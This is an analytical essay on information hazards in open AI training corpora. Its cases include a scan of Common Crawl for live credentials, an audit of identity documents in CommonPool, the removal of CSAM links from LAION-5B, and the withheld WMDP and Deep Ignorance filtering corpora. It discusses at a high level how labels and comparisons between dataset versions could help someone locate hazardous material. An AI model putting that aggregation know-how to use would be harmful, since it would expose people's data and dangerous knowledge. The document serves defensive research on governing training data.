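OLMoTrace (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) searches a chatbot's training data for long, unusual strings of words that appear in its answer, and shows the documents that contain them, in about 4.5 seconds on average. The largest model it supports was trained on 3.2 billion documents. A novice could ask in everyday words how to stop bees from swarming, get an answer in beekeepers' vocabulary, and then open training documents that use the same phrases. With an ordinary search engine, the user has to supply that vocabulary. In tests, an AI judge rated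 the first document OLMoTrace showed as relevant only about 63 per cent of the time.

OLMoTrace shows users at most ten documents for each matching string, chosen at random if there are more. Liu, Blanton and colleagues therefore overstate what users see when they say that it retrieves every match, while search engines may drop results for efficiency or profit. They warn that the tool could more easily expose problematic material in training data, and mention copyrighted text, personal information and toxic language, but not hazardous knowledge.

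Exact matching also fails when the wording changes. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) describes a test of OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace worked on very short passages but did much worse than another method on passages longer than 15 tokens, because each new name broke the match. Someone searching for a phrase about hives would likewise miss a document that says "colony boxes". Topic labels therefore help people who don't know a subject's distinctive terms well enough to use full-text search.

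### How much the labels add

Essential-Web's topic labels can be useful in a search even though, as defenders of release can point out, they do not isolate hazardous text. Even the narrowest subjects would contain about 24 million documents each if all thousand were the same size, and nearly all of those documents would be harmless. In the beekeeping example, suppose the user could filter only by a topic that covered one twenty-fourth of the corpus but kept nine tenths of the relevant documents. The relevant share of the results would rise from 0.9 per cent to about 16 per cent.

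A better reply is that people can now label text cheaply themselves. *Data Darwinism Part I* (2026) describes how another team used Essential AI's small labelling model to remove advertisements from its own scientific collection and sort the rest into nine disciplines. In *Olmix* (2026), researchers divided DCLM's text into WebOrganizer's 24 topics. Essential AI's model has also spread much further than its labelled corpus. The Hugging Face page for *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025) showed about 2.4 million downloads of the model and 39,100 of the corpus, though these counts include repeated and automated downloads.

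Someone with unlabelled text could run the classifier first and label only the million or so documents it selects. The order of the two steps does not affect the result, so they would also end up with 8,100 relevant documents and about 10,000 irrelevant ones. EAI-Distill-0.5b could label a million documents in four hours on one processor, for about $8. The 32-billion-parameter model, which was available before Essential-Web, would need about 200 hours and $400. The published labels therefore save very little time or money for anyone who already has the text and a working classifier.

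The labels save the most work for a newcomer who has no classifier and can't pick out good examples to train one. They supply a starting set already marked for format, correctness and level of education. An AI assistant could help with this too, so the advantage is probably shrinking.

Labels also help developers keep hazardous text out of their models. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) used a word list, which takes little compute, to pick out possible biology documents, then a classifier to decide which to remove. More than 91 per cent of the pretraining documents didn't have to go through the classifier. However, a developer who removes only what both steps select will leave some relevant documents behind. Using the two steps from the earlier example to remove everything on beekeeping would miss 1,900 of the 10,000 documents.

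A cautious developer could instead remove every document that either the label or the classifier selects. If their errors are independent, only about 100 beekeeping documents would remain, but 11 million irrelevant ones, or 1.1 per cent of the corpus, would also be removed. The same labels are in this respect more useful for removal than for search, because a developer can do without that much harmless text, while a person looking for something to read can't go through it all.

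This protects only the models of developers who choose to filter, and the documents stay in the published corpus unless the publisher removes them. Essential AI was well placed to do some of that screening. Running a model as small as EAI-Distill-0.5b over 24 million documents, the average for one narrow subject, would take about 95 processor-hours and cost less than $200. The company would first have needed a model trained to recognise hazardous text, and would have had to keep the resulting list of documents private.

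## Live credentials and identity documents found by scanning bulk web data

The beekeeping searches described so far were hypothetical, but Truffle Security, which makes software for finding leaked passwords, actually searched Common Crawl's December 2024 archive for credentials. These are passwords and the secret keys that programs send to online services to get access. Developers sometimes leave such keys in a web page's source code, where anyone can read them. Leon (2025), in *Research finds 12,000 ‘Live’ API Keys and Passwords in DeepSeek's Training Data*, reports that the company found 11,908 credentials that still worked.

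### One archive and twenty servers

Leon describes the archive as 400 terabytes of data from 2.67 billion pages. The 400 terabytes is roughly its size after decompression. According to Common Crawl's *December 2024 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2024), the files that people download are about a fifth as large, so a connection of one gigabit per second could fetch them in a little over eight days.

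Truffle Security ran 20 servers, each with 16 processors and 32 gigabytes of memory, on Amazon's cloud, which also stores the archive. The servers worked through 90,000 files one at a time. Software picked out strings that looked like credentials and tested them with the services that had issued them, and the company counted only those that worked. Leon doesn't give the running time, but each server had about 4,500 files, which would take three days at one minute per file or a month at ten.

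The credentials appeared on 2.76 million pages, about one in a thousand of those in the archive. About 63 per cent of the credentials were on more than one page, and a single key for a service that rates how walkable neighbourhoods are appeared 57,029 times. The other 37 per cent, about 4,400 credentials, were each on only one page.

Truffle Security's scan is unusually direct evidence about enumeration, because the company could count the credentials it found. The Supreme Court had to infer from the FBI's spending that compiling records made a difference, and the Justice Department had to forecast the effects of posting the chemical-plant scenarios. All the credentials Truffle Security found were public, in the sense that a website had sent them to a crawler that asked for the page, and a person who suspected a particular site could have checked it with a browser. But ordinary search engines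 index the text a page displays, not its code, and they don't return complete lists. With the archive, Truffle Security could list every working credential that its software recognised in more than 2.6 billion pages, including thousands on sites it had no reason to suspect.

Truffle Security also didn't have to crawl the web itself, because Common Crawl had already spent two weeks fetching pages from 47.5 million hosts. The company read the copies on Amazon's servers, so website owners could not notice or block the search. But the services that issued the keys could have noticed the company testing those keys.

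Some software firms put the same key on several clients' sites, which Leon says makes it "trivial to identify their customers". Anyone who sorts the pages by key can reconstruct a firm's client list, even if no single page contains it.

### Limits of the scan

A commentator at the SANS Internet Storm Center, which monitors online threats, said the finding shouldn't be surprising because Google and other crawlers had already made public data searchable in much the same way. That comparison is fair for someone looking for a few leaked keys, but users can't download the source code of billions of pages from a search engine to test. The commentator also noted that Common Crawl keeps many old pages, while search engines focus on current ones.

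Demir, Vekaria and colleagues (2026) argue in *Keys on Doormats* that the count probably overstates the danger, because it includes keys that their owners meant to be public. They also argue that it misses most leaks, because Common Crawl stores a page as the server first sends it, without most of what a browser then loads. They searched HTTP Archive, another free bulk archive, which records everything that a browser loads on about ten million popular sites. They checked keys for only 14 services and found 1,748 that worked. The key was in the page's initial code in only about 5 per cent of cases, so even a complete list of the keys in an archive can omit many of those on the web. The two totals aren't comparable, because Truffle Security covered many more types of credential.

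The search software flagged about two million strings, and fewer than one in a thousand proved valid. Without an automatic final test, nobody could have picked out the working keys at a reasonable cost.

The results don't carry over directly to curated corpora. Truffle Security scanned the raw archive, and text extraction discards much of the code where the keys were. The title of Leon's post refers to DeepSeek's training data, but DeepSeek presumably processed the raw pages before training on them. Corpus builders can also lower the risk by masking sensitive strings that have a regular form. FineWeb's pipelines replace e-mail addresses and public IP addresses, as *EngGPT2* notes, although names and phone numbers may remain. *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?* (2026) reports placeholders in 3.74 per cent of a sample of Slovak documents from FineWeb2, and a surviving e-mail address in 0.009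 per cent.

Credentials are also easier to recognise and check than technical documents, and much easier to misuse. Many have a standard format, a computer can confirm that they work, and they give immediate access to anyone who has them. Demir and colleagues recall that in 2016 attackers found an Amazon key in public code and used it to reach Uber's data on 57 million people.

| Item | How software finds it | How someone confirms a match | What the finder still needs |
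|---|---|---|---|
| Working key | Standard format | Automatic test with the issuing service | Very little |
| Résumé or identity document in a picture | Words in the picture or its caption | A person looks at it | A way to exploit the details |
| Beekeeping manual | Subject labels or a classifier | Someone who knows bees reads it | Hives, tools and practice |

### Identity documents in CommonPool

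DataComp CommonPool is an image dataset from the project that later produced DCLM. Its curators released it in 2023 with 12.8 billion pairs of images and captions from Common Crawl snapshots taken between 2014 and 2022. They warned that it very probably contained sensitive data, and their download software blurs faces by default. They said they took such steps to "prevent making sensitive content more accessible", so they accepted that collecting public images can make them easier to reach.

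Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025), in *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, audited the smallest version of the dataset, a random sample of 12.8 million pairs, or 0.1 per cent of the whole. They used software to extract text from the images and to flag possible personal details in that text and in the captions. They then checked the flagged items by eye, because the software often flagged random digits as identity numbers.

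The sample contained credit cards with names and security codes, driver's licences, passports, US social security numbers and birth certificates, including some children's documents. The team did not count these, so the audit does not show how common they are. In one case, the team traced a social security number in a military document to a social media account in the same person's name. The copy in CommonPool came from a different site, so deleting the original post would not have removed it.

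The team did count job applications, starting with a keyword search that produced 3,634 downloadable images. Of these, 805 showed legible résumés or cover letters that were not obviously fake. For 168 of the applicants, the team found a public profile or news article that matched the document on at least three details, such as job title and city. Some of these applicants had given a disability, their children's dates of birth or a passport number.

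The sample was a thousandth of the dataset, so the count of 168 documents scales up to about 168,000 in the whole. The standard error of the sample count is about √168, or 13. After adjusting for the several estimates they made, Hong, Hutson and colleagues give a 95 per cent interval of 136,000 to 200,000, which covers only sampling error. The number of real applications is probably higher, since the search relied on English keywords and left out people with no profile to match. But the estimate is of images, and the number of people is likely to be lower because image-hosting sites duplicate many of the documents.

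Checking the results was a much bigger obstacle for identity documents than for credentials. The same keyword search over all of CommonPool would return about 3.6 million images. At ten seconds each, looking through them would take 10,000 hours, or about five years of full-time work. AI models that can read images have greatly reduced the human labour this sorting requires, so the size of the task gives less protection than it used to.

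The audit also found that the curators' software had missed human faces that should have been blurred. In a random sample of 100,000 images, the researchers confirmed 854 with missed faces, which implies at least 100 million such images in the whole dataset, though most of the faces were very small. Where the software did find a face, the release includes its position in the image so that the download program can blur it. A user can switch off the blurring and use the positions to extract the faces, just as someone can use topic labels meant for removing material to find it.

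### The argument about "publicly available" data

Hong, Hutson and colleagues argue that a dataset's compilers can't answer privacy concerns by saying the material was already public, partly because collecting scattered material destroys its practical obscurity. They also draw on a theory that privacy depends on whether information moves in a way that suits the setting in which someone shared it. A person who posts a résumé wants employers to read it, and many of the résumés in CommonPool went online before AI image generators were in common use.

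European data protection law covers personal data even when anyone can view it. California and Oregon exempt "publicly available" information from their privacy laws, but a business that claims people published their own details needs a reasonable basis for believing so. A crawler can't tell a deliberate post from a leaked file or a picture someone else uploaded. Hong, Hutson and colleagues conclude that the exemption can't cover a whole crawled dataset.

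It is also hard to determine later what a page showed when it was crawled. About a fifth of the links in the sample failed in April 2025, though all had worked two years earlier. One site that accounts for roughly 0.4 per cent of the samples now shows a login screen, and the dataset does not indicate whether it did when it was crawled.

No court has endorsed this reading in the cases they discuss, and the reading probably leaves more of the dataset exempt than their conclusion suggests. Both states also exempt government records and widely distributed media, and the team accepts that some images come from news sites. Their argument is strongest for leaked files and identity documents.

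It is weaker for hazardous knowledge, because people who write technical papers usually want strangers to read them, and the papers need not reveal anything about a private person. But if an organisation posts an internal manual by mistake, the manual can enter a corpus the same way the résumés did, so its presence there doesn't show that anyone decided to publish it.

### Defenders with the same access

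Leon says that Common Crawl is not to blame for the leaked keys, because developers put them on pages it doesn't control. He adds that it should not have to redact them, because it exists to supply public data for research such as this. Truffle Security benefits from free data to scan, but the argument has some merit, because redaction would have left the keys on the live websites and denied defenders a list of them. However, it would also have protected the owners from anyone else who scanned the archive.

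Because the company had the full list, it could go to the services whose customers were most affected, and together they revoked or replaced several thousand keys. The company had no practical way to explain the problem to some 12,000 website owners, many of whom didn't know how their sites worked.

Demir and colleagues sent 9,746 e-mails to the site owners and the outside firms whose code exposed keys, and 58 per cent of the e-mails bounced. Within two weeks the number of exposed keys on the sites had halved, but owners had revoked only about 26 per cent of the working keys. Revocation matters more than deletion, because a key deleted from a page still works for anyone who finds it in an archived copy.

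Truffle Security later ran a similar scan for a different problem. Leon, in *Google API Keys Weren't Secrets. But then Gemini Changed the Rules*, explains that Google had long told developers they could safely show certain keys on their pages, for example to display a map. If a developer later turned on Gemini, Google's AI service, in the same project, the old key could also give access to private files stored there. Truffle Security found 2,863 such keys in the November 2025 crawl, which held 2.29 billion pages (Vaughan, 2025, *November 2025 Crawl and Web Graphs*). Google at first said the behaviour was intended, but after seeing examples from its own websites, it asked for the full list and began to restrict the keys.

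One of Google's own keys had been on a public page since at least February 2023, before developers could use Gemini in this way. Anyone who screened a crawl from that time would have correctly judged the key harmless. A technical document could likewise become more useful to an attacker after a later discovery or the release of a new tool, so screening a corpus once, before release, can't catch everything.

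The CommonPool audit supports EleutherAI's argument that outsiders need access to training data to hold developers to account. Hong, Hutson and colleagues could test the curators' privacy measures only because the dataset was open. They acknowledged that others could copy their methods and that the audit might make developers more secretive to avoid legal risk. To limit harm, they kept the images on a secure server and altered the details in their published examples so that nobody could search for the originals.

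Neither case shows that open access helps defenders more than attackers, because an attacker who ran the same scan would have no reason to announce it. Demir and colleagues found that keys stayed exposed for an average of 12 months, which leaves plenty of time to exploit an archived copy. But services can cancel keys and banks can cancel credit cards, which makes every copy useless. Defenders have no similar remedy for hazardous knowledge in a technical document that people have already downloaded.

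## LAION-5B: a dataset of links to public images

LAION-5B, one of the best-known open datasets in AI, listed the web addresses of 5.85 billion images with a caption for each, but did not contain the images themselves. In December 2023 LAION, the German nonprofit that published it, withdrew the dataset because a few thousand of the addresses led to suspected images of child sexual abuse. LAION responded that it had only linked to the public web. It then spent eight months repairing the dataset, which other people had already copied.

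### What LAION added to the crawl

LAION wanted to give outsiders the kind of data that large companies kept private. OpenAI had trained CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, on a private set of 400 million image-caption pairs, while the largest open English collection had about 100 million.

Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022), in *LAION-5B*, describe building a much bigger dataset from Common Crawl. They collected image addresses along with the alt text, the description a web author adds for people who can't see the picture. They downloaded the pictures, used CLIP to score how well each one matched its description, and discarded about 90 per cent of some 50 billion. For the rest, they published the address, caption, dimensions and several scores, including one that let users filter out sexual content. They also ran a website where anyone could search the collection. LAION-5B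 was therefore a curated corpus like FineWeb, although it held image addresses instead of text.

The team tried to remove illegal images but kept and tagged offensive ones, partly to help researchers who study filtering. It strongly advised people to use the dataset only for academic research, but the makers of Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator, trained their model on parts of it. Hong, Hutson and colleagues cite LAION-5B as evidence that people use public data regardless of what its curators intended.

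### The Stanford findings

David Thiel, chief technologist of the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group that studied online harms, reported the problem in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (2023), where CSAM stands for child sexual abuse material. The study relied mainly on known-image matching, in which software compares an image's digital fingerprint with those of abuse images that child-protection organisations have already identified. According to the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*, the researchers did not view the images. They reported the images' web addresses to organisations in the United States and Canada, and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection confirmed matches where it could.

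404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* (2023) reports that the study found 3,226 suspected images of child sexual abuse and that outside organisations validated 1,008 of them. There was about one suspected image for every 1.8 million entries.

The true number was probably higher. Thiel told Hendrix (2023), in the interview *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*, that about 30 per cent of the addresses the team checked no longer worked. Thiel's "gut feeling" was that the dataset had contained two to five times as many such images as the team found, but nobody has tested that guess.

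Thiel thought the abuse images had probably influenced what image generators could produce, but did not claim that the influence was large. The case against the dataset doesn't depend on that influence. However many copies already exist, every further copy of an abuse image harms the person in it, and possessing one is a crime. The marginal-risk test is therefore a poor guide here.

### The links-only defence

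LAION took its datasets down on 19 December 2023, the day before the Stanford report came out. Its statement said that the datasets "offer only links to content on the public web, with no images", and that LAION had filtered out illegal content before release (LAION, 2023). LAION had used the defence that it only provides links before. When a patient found private medical photographs through a LAION dataset in 2022, a LAION engineer replied that the best remedy was to ask the website to stop hosting them, Ars Technica reported. LAION's *Questions, answered* likewise says that somebody else must have rebuilt any version that contains images.

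Deleting an image from its host breaks the link in every copy of the dataset, while the image stays online if only the link is deleted. But training on the images requires downloading them, and LAION supplied free software to do this. Schuhmann and colleagues estimated that ten machines could download the whole collection in a week. Anyone who had done so probably held some illegal images without knowing it, and deleting the originals from their hosts would not remove those copies.

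Thiel told 404 Media that because people used the dataset to train models, "you can't argue that it's just like having a copy of the internet". *Top AI image generators are getting trained on thousands of illegal pictures* (O'Brien and Hadero, 2023) quotes him as saying that such a collection should have stayed within a research operation, if anyone made it at all, and that nobody should have released it openly without far more rigorous checks. He told Hendrix that LAION could have filtered out every image then on the known lists if it had consulted a child-safety organisation while assembling the data.

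The organisations involved each placed responsibility on others. Common Crawl's director told O'Brien and Hadero that it was "incumbent on" LAION to scan and filter what it took. LAION pointed to the websites, and Hugging Face, which distributed the dataset, told 404 Media that users are responsible for what they upload. LAION had at least some warning. 404 Media found that LAION's lead engineer had written in 2021 that distributing a link to such an image could count as illegal, and that there was "no guarantee" the filters had caught everything. In 2023 it was unclear how American law would treat a list of links.

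### The 2024 repair

LAION says it learned of the findings from Bloomberg one day before the report appeared, although the Stanford team had started work in September. It complains that researchers who find a security problem normally warn the affected organisation first. The Stanford team had taken the more urgent step by reporting the addresses, since a host that removes an image breaks the link to it in every copy of the dataset. Still, warning LAION earlier would probably have taken little effort and might have got the dataset out of circulation sooner.

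To repair the dataset, LAION (2024) worked with the Stanford group, the Canadian Centre for Child Protection and Britain's Internet Watch Foundation. The British and Canadian organisations supplied about 16 million fingerprints of known images and addresses. LAION already had fingerprints of the images in its dataset, which it had calculated in early 2023 to detect whether the picture behind a link had been swapped. It could therefore compare the two sets without opening any suspect links.

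After the comparison, LAION removed 2,236 links, including all 1,008 that outside organisations had validated for Stanford. LAION calls this number an upper bound, because many of the links were probably dead by then, and says it refutes estimates of "many thousands". The bound is sound for images on the lists, but matching can't count unlisted images, so it doesn't settle whether Thiel's guess was right.

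In August 2024 LAION released the result as Re-LAION-5B, in two versions. Broader content filters removed about 65 million pairs from the research version. The "research-safe" version leaves out about 176 million pairs, including most of the pornography. LAION puts the new total at 5.53 billion pairs, which is lower than those removals alone would leave. It also deleted 399 links that Human Rights Watch had reported for exposing children's private details, though it could confirm the problem in only some of them. Both versions are free, but users have to give their affiliation and accept conditions. LAION still asks for contact information on the page for the English research-safe version.

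LAION concluded that filters alone are not reliable enough and advised other builders to get lists of known material from expert organisations. In doing so, it largely conceded Thiel's criticism of the original release. In 2023 Thiel had told 404 Media that the LAION datasets "just need to be scratched", but ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* reports that he later commended the cleaned version as a significant improvement and wanted developers to withdraw the "tainted models" next.

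Releasing Re-LAION-5B could not change models already trained on the original dataset or remove old copies of the dataset. The company Runway removed an early version of Stable Diffusion from Hugging Face the day before Re-LAION-5B came out, but many people had already downloaded it. Copies of the original dataset also reappeared. In *Access to this dataset has been disabled*, Hugging Face explains that it blocked what seemed to be one of them and directs visitors to the new version.

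### A list of removals is an index

Thiel began the study expecting to find the links to abuse images and get them deleted. He told Hendrix that this was harder than it looked, because open datasets usually sit in repositories that record every change. If LAION had deleted only those links, the change log would have listed the addresses of abuse images. Hiding the log would not have helped, since anyone with an old copy of the dataset could have found the deleted links by comparing it with the new one.

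People with old copies of the dataset still needed a way to clean them, so LAION removed tens of millions of other links at the same time. Someone with an old copy can compare it with Re-LAION-5B and delete everything missing from the new version, without learning which few thousand links prompted the repair. LAION therefore considers the comparison safe to share, and says that losing so many harmless entries hardly affects research. *MONET* (2026), an image dataset, kept only those English LAION pairs that also appear in the safer release, which removed 1.29 million images from its collection.

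A text publisher could copy this method, but it would hide the targeted documents less well, because anyone with the old corpus has the full documents and can sort them by subject. Suppose a publisher deletes 10,000 documents on beekeeping from a corpus of a billion, along with some others to disguise the choice of subject. A reader compares the two versions and runs the classifier from the earlier example on the deleted documents. It finds 90 per cent of beekeeping documents and wrongly selects 0.1 per cent of unrelated ones. Suppose it also wrongly selects 1 per cent of documents on agriculture in general.

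| Documents deleted as cover | Beekeeping documents found | Other documents selected | Share on beekeeping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million at random | 9,000 | 1,000 | 90% |
| 100 million at random | 9,000 | 100,000 | 8% |
| 10 million on agriculture | 9,000 | about 100,000 | 8% |

Running the same classifier over the whole original corpus would give a share of 0.9 per cent. So even if the publisher deleted a random tenth of the corpus as cover, the deletion would still make beekeeping documents about nine times easier to pick out. Deleting documents on a neighbouring subject instead is ten times as efficient, but it removes most of the corpus's agriculture documents.

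Publishing only fingerprints of the deleted documents would not solve the problem either, because anyone with the old corpus could fingerprint its contents and look for matches. In LAION's case, the child-protection organisations gave their lists to a partner they knew, so the lists did not become public.

### Which lessons apply to hazardous text

LAION's partners could tell it which links to delete because lawmakers and experts had already decided what counts as child sexual abuse material. Only a few authorised organisations have a lawful reason to hold such images, so the only difficulty was finding them. Hazardous text, by contrast, is mostly lawful to own and mostly dual-use, meaning that it has both legitimate and harmful applications. A paper that would help an attacker may also help a hospital. Deleting too much text would therefore remove useful material, whereas LAION could drop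 3 per cent of its pairs and still have links to billions of ordinary pictures.

There is also no agreed list of hazardous texts. Someone would have to judge each document, and RAND's screening of federal maps showed how many harmless items look dangerous at first. Matching documents against a list would be easier, since corpus builders could use their deduplication software, though it would miss translations and thorough rewrites. But they lack an institution with the authority to compile such a list and the means to keep it secure. Researchers who have sorted hazardous biology papers for safety work have withheld the result, which protects the list but leaves other corpus builders without one.

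A text corpus keeps the words of a page after the owner takes the page down, so the advice to ask the host doesn't carry over. A publisher could instead release only addresses, as LAION does, and leave users to fetch the pages themselves. A deletion would then take effect for everyone who had not yet downloaded the page, but two teams working a year apart would train on different text, which would spoil comparisons between their models.

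The case for openness does apply to LAION-5B. Thiel acknowledged to Hendrix that he could do the study only because LAION had published its data, and he argued that outsiders should be able to audit the training sets of closed models too. The developers of closed models can also audit their own training data. O'Brien and Hadero report that Google decided in 2022 not to release Imagen, its image generator, after an audit found pornography and racist slurs in the LAION dataset used to train it.

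An audit of a text corpus would be harder to act on than Thiel's. Thiel could publish the counts and send the addresses to organisations that work to get such images taken down. Someone who found a dangerous but lawful document in a corpus could ask the publisher to drop it from the next version, but the website hosting it would usually have no duty to remove it.

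## WMDP and Deep Ignorance: public papers withheld once sorted

There is no agreed list of hazardous texts, but AI safety researchers have made something close to one for biology. It is a collection of 24,453 scientific papers that belongs to the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP). All the papers come from PubMed, a free public index of biomedical research, but the researchers share the collection only on request. The Deep Ignorance project later used the same papers to find similar text in a public web corpus and did not publish the text it found. In both cases, the researchers withheld a selection drawn from material that was mostly public already.

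### Open questions and restricted papers

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) presents a public test of how much language models know about biological, chemical and computer attacks. A test that asked directly for dangerous facts would itself be dangerous, so the questions cover related knowledge, such as an earlier step in the same work or one component of it. A test of knowledge about breeding queen bees could similarly ask about the life cycle of drones.

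*The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) describes 4,157 multiple-choice questions, which cost more than $200,000 to develop. The conference version has 3,668. At least two experts checked each question for quality, and two more judged whether each biology and chemistry question was too sensitive to publish. Lawyers then reviewed the set for compliance with US export controls.

The team removed 122 biology questions as too sensitive and kept them as a private test. Two open-weight models scored about the same on the private questions as on the public ones, both before and after the team tried to remove the relevant knowledge from the models. This suggests the public questions are a fair substitute for the private ones, at least for models of that size.

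The benchmark's other purpose is to help researchers develop unlearning, which means training a finished model further so that it loses its knowledge of a subject. The method needs a forget corpus of documents on that subject and a retain corpus on subjects the model should keep. Li, Pan and colleagues built the biology forget corpus from papers the experts had used to write the questions. They also collected 66,360 papers on general biology from PubMed as a possible retain corpus, and released those publicly.

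The WMDP paper's unlearning method cut one model's accuracy on the biology questions from 65.5 to 29.3 per cent, where guessing would score 25. The model's overall score on MMLU, a general exam, fell only from 58.5 to 57.0 per cent, but its accuracy on MMLU's introductory virology questions fell from 52.4 to 22.9 per cent, so it had also lost a good deal of ordinary medical knowledge.

### The reason for caution

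Li, Pan and colleagues wrote indirect questions because, they say, building a dataset of sensitive information "would increase the attack capabilities of malicious actors". In support, they cite Kevin Esvelt's *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* (2018) and *Information hazards in biotechnology* (2019) by Gregory Lewis and four colleagues. An information hazard is a risk that comes from spreading true information. Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, also co-wrote the WMDP paper.

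The sentence is about the test questions, and the paper gives no separate reason for restricting the forget corpus, but the same reasoning seems to apply. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that led the project, made a similar point when it described the unlearning method in AI Safety Newsletter's *Measuring and Reducing Hazardous Knowledge in LLMs*. It wrote that merely gathering the hazardous information would be risky, because someone could leak or steal it.

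This is the aggregation argument in a strong form. Li, Pan and colleagues accept that much of the knowledge they test is easy to find. They say that a person with little skill could get most of the material in some of the biology topics from routine online sources, and that many of the questions come from open-access papers. If they are right, the sensitive part is the experts' judgement about which papers belong together, rather than anything new in the papers' text.

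The treatment of the two biology collections fits this reading. Both consist of papers from the same free index, but they differ in what the experts were looking for. Anyone may download the general collection, while users have to request the other. A list of the restricted collection's 24,453 catalogue numbers, which would take up less space than a photograph, would reveal the selection as well as the full texts would.

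PubMed is also a much stronger baseline than the raw crawl. A trained biologist can search it by subject for free and follow the references, so the forget corpus might save that person some weeks of work. A novice would gain more from the selection but would struggle to use it, since spending even half a minute on each paper's opening would take about 200 hours. A collection this size is better suited to training a model than to reading.

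### Access terms then and now

At first, researchers applied for access through an online form run by SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit that helped build the benchmark. The form was still online in November 2025. On its opening page, applicants enter their name, e-mail address, all institutional affiliations and a list of every collaborator who might see the papers. Academic researchers must also name the head of their laboratory. Applicants agree not to share the dataset with anyone outside their list without permission.

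The form includes an instruction to write to SecureBio if the dataset has not arrived within 24 hours. That leaves little time to check who applicants are, so the form probably does more to record their names and obtain a promise from them than to block access. The record may still deter some people planning an attack, since they have reason not to leave their own name or a false one that investigators could trace.

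The corpus is now on Hugging Face as well. *Deep Ignorance* says that users must register to download it and that researchers can apply there for access. The Center for AI Safety's *WMDP Benchmark* page lists the corpus alongside the questions and the general biology papers. When the page was captured, it showed 565 downloads of the restricted papers and about 1,900 of the general ones. These counts include repeated downloads, and the two sets have different uses, so the gap is poor evidence of how many people the restriction turns away. But the restricted papers have clearly reached more than a handful of computers, and anyone with a copy could share it despite promising not to.

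WMDP's arrangement is similar to the one Congress made for chemical-plant data, which qualified researchers could have if they did not pass it on. Child-protection organisations set tighter conditions when they gave LAION their lists of abuse images, and the two sides were partners who knew each other. WMDP's arrangement is a very small burden on honest researchers and keeps the collection out of search results and the next web crawl, but it would not stop someone who was willing to lie on a form.

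### How Deep Ignorance filtered DCLM

Unlearning does not stop people from teaching an open-weight model the subject again, as Li, Pan and colleagues themselves reported. The Deep Ignorance project, by researchers at EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, therefore tried to keep the knowledge out of the model from the start. Kyle O'Brien of EleutherAI led the filtering and training, and Stephen Casper of the UK institute led the tests of how well the safeguards held.

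The team started from a deduplicated version of DCLM and used about 410 million documents for pretraining. A shorter final phase used another 89 million documents, half of the text from the web and the rest from academic papers, Wikipedia, question-and-answer sites and practice exercises. The filter has two stages:

1. Word list: software looks for some 6,000 specialist terms that an AI model extracted from the WMDP papers. A document with fewer than two of them stays in the corpus.
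2. Classifier: a small language model reads the documents that the list flagged and estimates the probability that each is on the target subject. Documents above a chosen threshold are removed.

For the two models it studied most, the team filtered the pretraining data with the word list alone, removing 8.42 per cent of documents, or about 34.5 million. In the final phase, the word list alone removed 9.36 per cent of documents for one model, and the list and classifier together removed 4.96 per cent for the other.

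The table combines those shares with scores from the model card for EleutherAI's *deep-ignorance-unfiltered*. The biology score is for WMDP questions that the model had to complete without seeing the possible answers together. Guessing would give a score of 25 per cent.

| Filter | Pretraining documents removed | Final-phase documents removed | Biology score | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
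| List and classifier throughout, high threshold | 0.94% | 2.02% | 29.4% | 44.1% |
| List, with the classifier added in the final phase | 8.42% | 4.96% | 26.8% | 44.8% |
| List only | 8.42% | 9.36% | 24.4% | 43.2% |

Both main filters brought the biology score close to the level of guessing, while general knowledge hardly changed. The filters looked less effective on ordinary multiple-choice questions, where the two filtered models still scored about 34 and 35 per cent, compared with 43 for the unfiltered model. The team had already dropped 405 questions from that test because three other models could pick the right answer without seeing the question. The models have 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and even the unfiltered one was far from expert.

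### Why the shares removed overstate the hazard

The team erred on the side of removing too much, so these figures don't mean that a twelfth of DCLM is dangerous. The classifier usually ran with a threshold of about 1 per cent, so the team removed a document if any part of it had slightly more than a one-in-a-hundred chance of being on the subject.

The published samples of removed text include an article on oil prices during the pandemic, the Wikipedia entry for a cancelled basketball tournament and a programmer's question about making software harder to reverse-engineer. Filtering also removed a set of French translation exercises, apparently because the classifier was trained only on English text.

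The project's own data suggest that roughly eight of every nine documents removed by the word list were off the subject. To train the classifier, the team had Llama 3.3, an open-weight model, label about 75,000 web documents that the word list had flagged. It labelled 8,538 of them, or 11.4 per cent, as on the target subject. The word list flagged 8.42 per cent of the pretraining mix, so if the sample was typical, about 0.96 per cent of the mix was on the subject. The filter with the high threshold removed a similar share, 0.94 per cent, though the two figures are not independent because the classifier learned partly from Llama's labels.

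Even the remaining 1 per cent or so is not hazardous in the sense that matters here. By design, WMDP also covers knowledge adjacent to hazardous knowledge, and EleutherAI's article on *Deep Ignorance* describes this adjacent knowledge as not unsafe in itself. Much of it is ordinary medical research, and the papers shown as examples of removed text cover subjects such as bowel disease and hepatitis patients.

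The filter with the high threshold also achieved about three fifths of the strictest filter's reduction in the biology score, while removing only a ninth as many pretraining documents. Each setting has only one trained model, so small differences between rows may be chance. The comparison still suggests that a careful filter could achieve most of the reduction while removing much less text. The team thinks building better filters only requires ordinary engineering.

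### What the project released

The project published its models, its code and a detailed account of its method, but out of "an abundance of caution" it did not release its "dataset of filtered pretraining data". The phrase could mean either the documents that passed the filter or those that failed. The project's Hugging Face collection, *Deep Ignorance*, contains neither, but it does include the original mixes for both training phases, with notes that they are unfiltered.

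Withholding the cleaned mix as well as the removed documents makes sense, because comparing the mix with the original would expose the removals, as with LAION's two releases. How much the removed documents would reveal depends on the filter's precision. Suppose that 1 per cent of a corpus is about beekeeping. If a rough filter removes 8.42 per cent of all documents, including 98 per cent of those on beekeeping, about 12 per cent of the removed documents are about beekeeping. If a more precise filter removes 0.94 per cent of all documents, including 90 per cent of those on beekeeping, the share is about 96 per cent.

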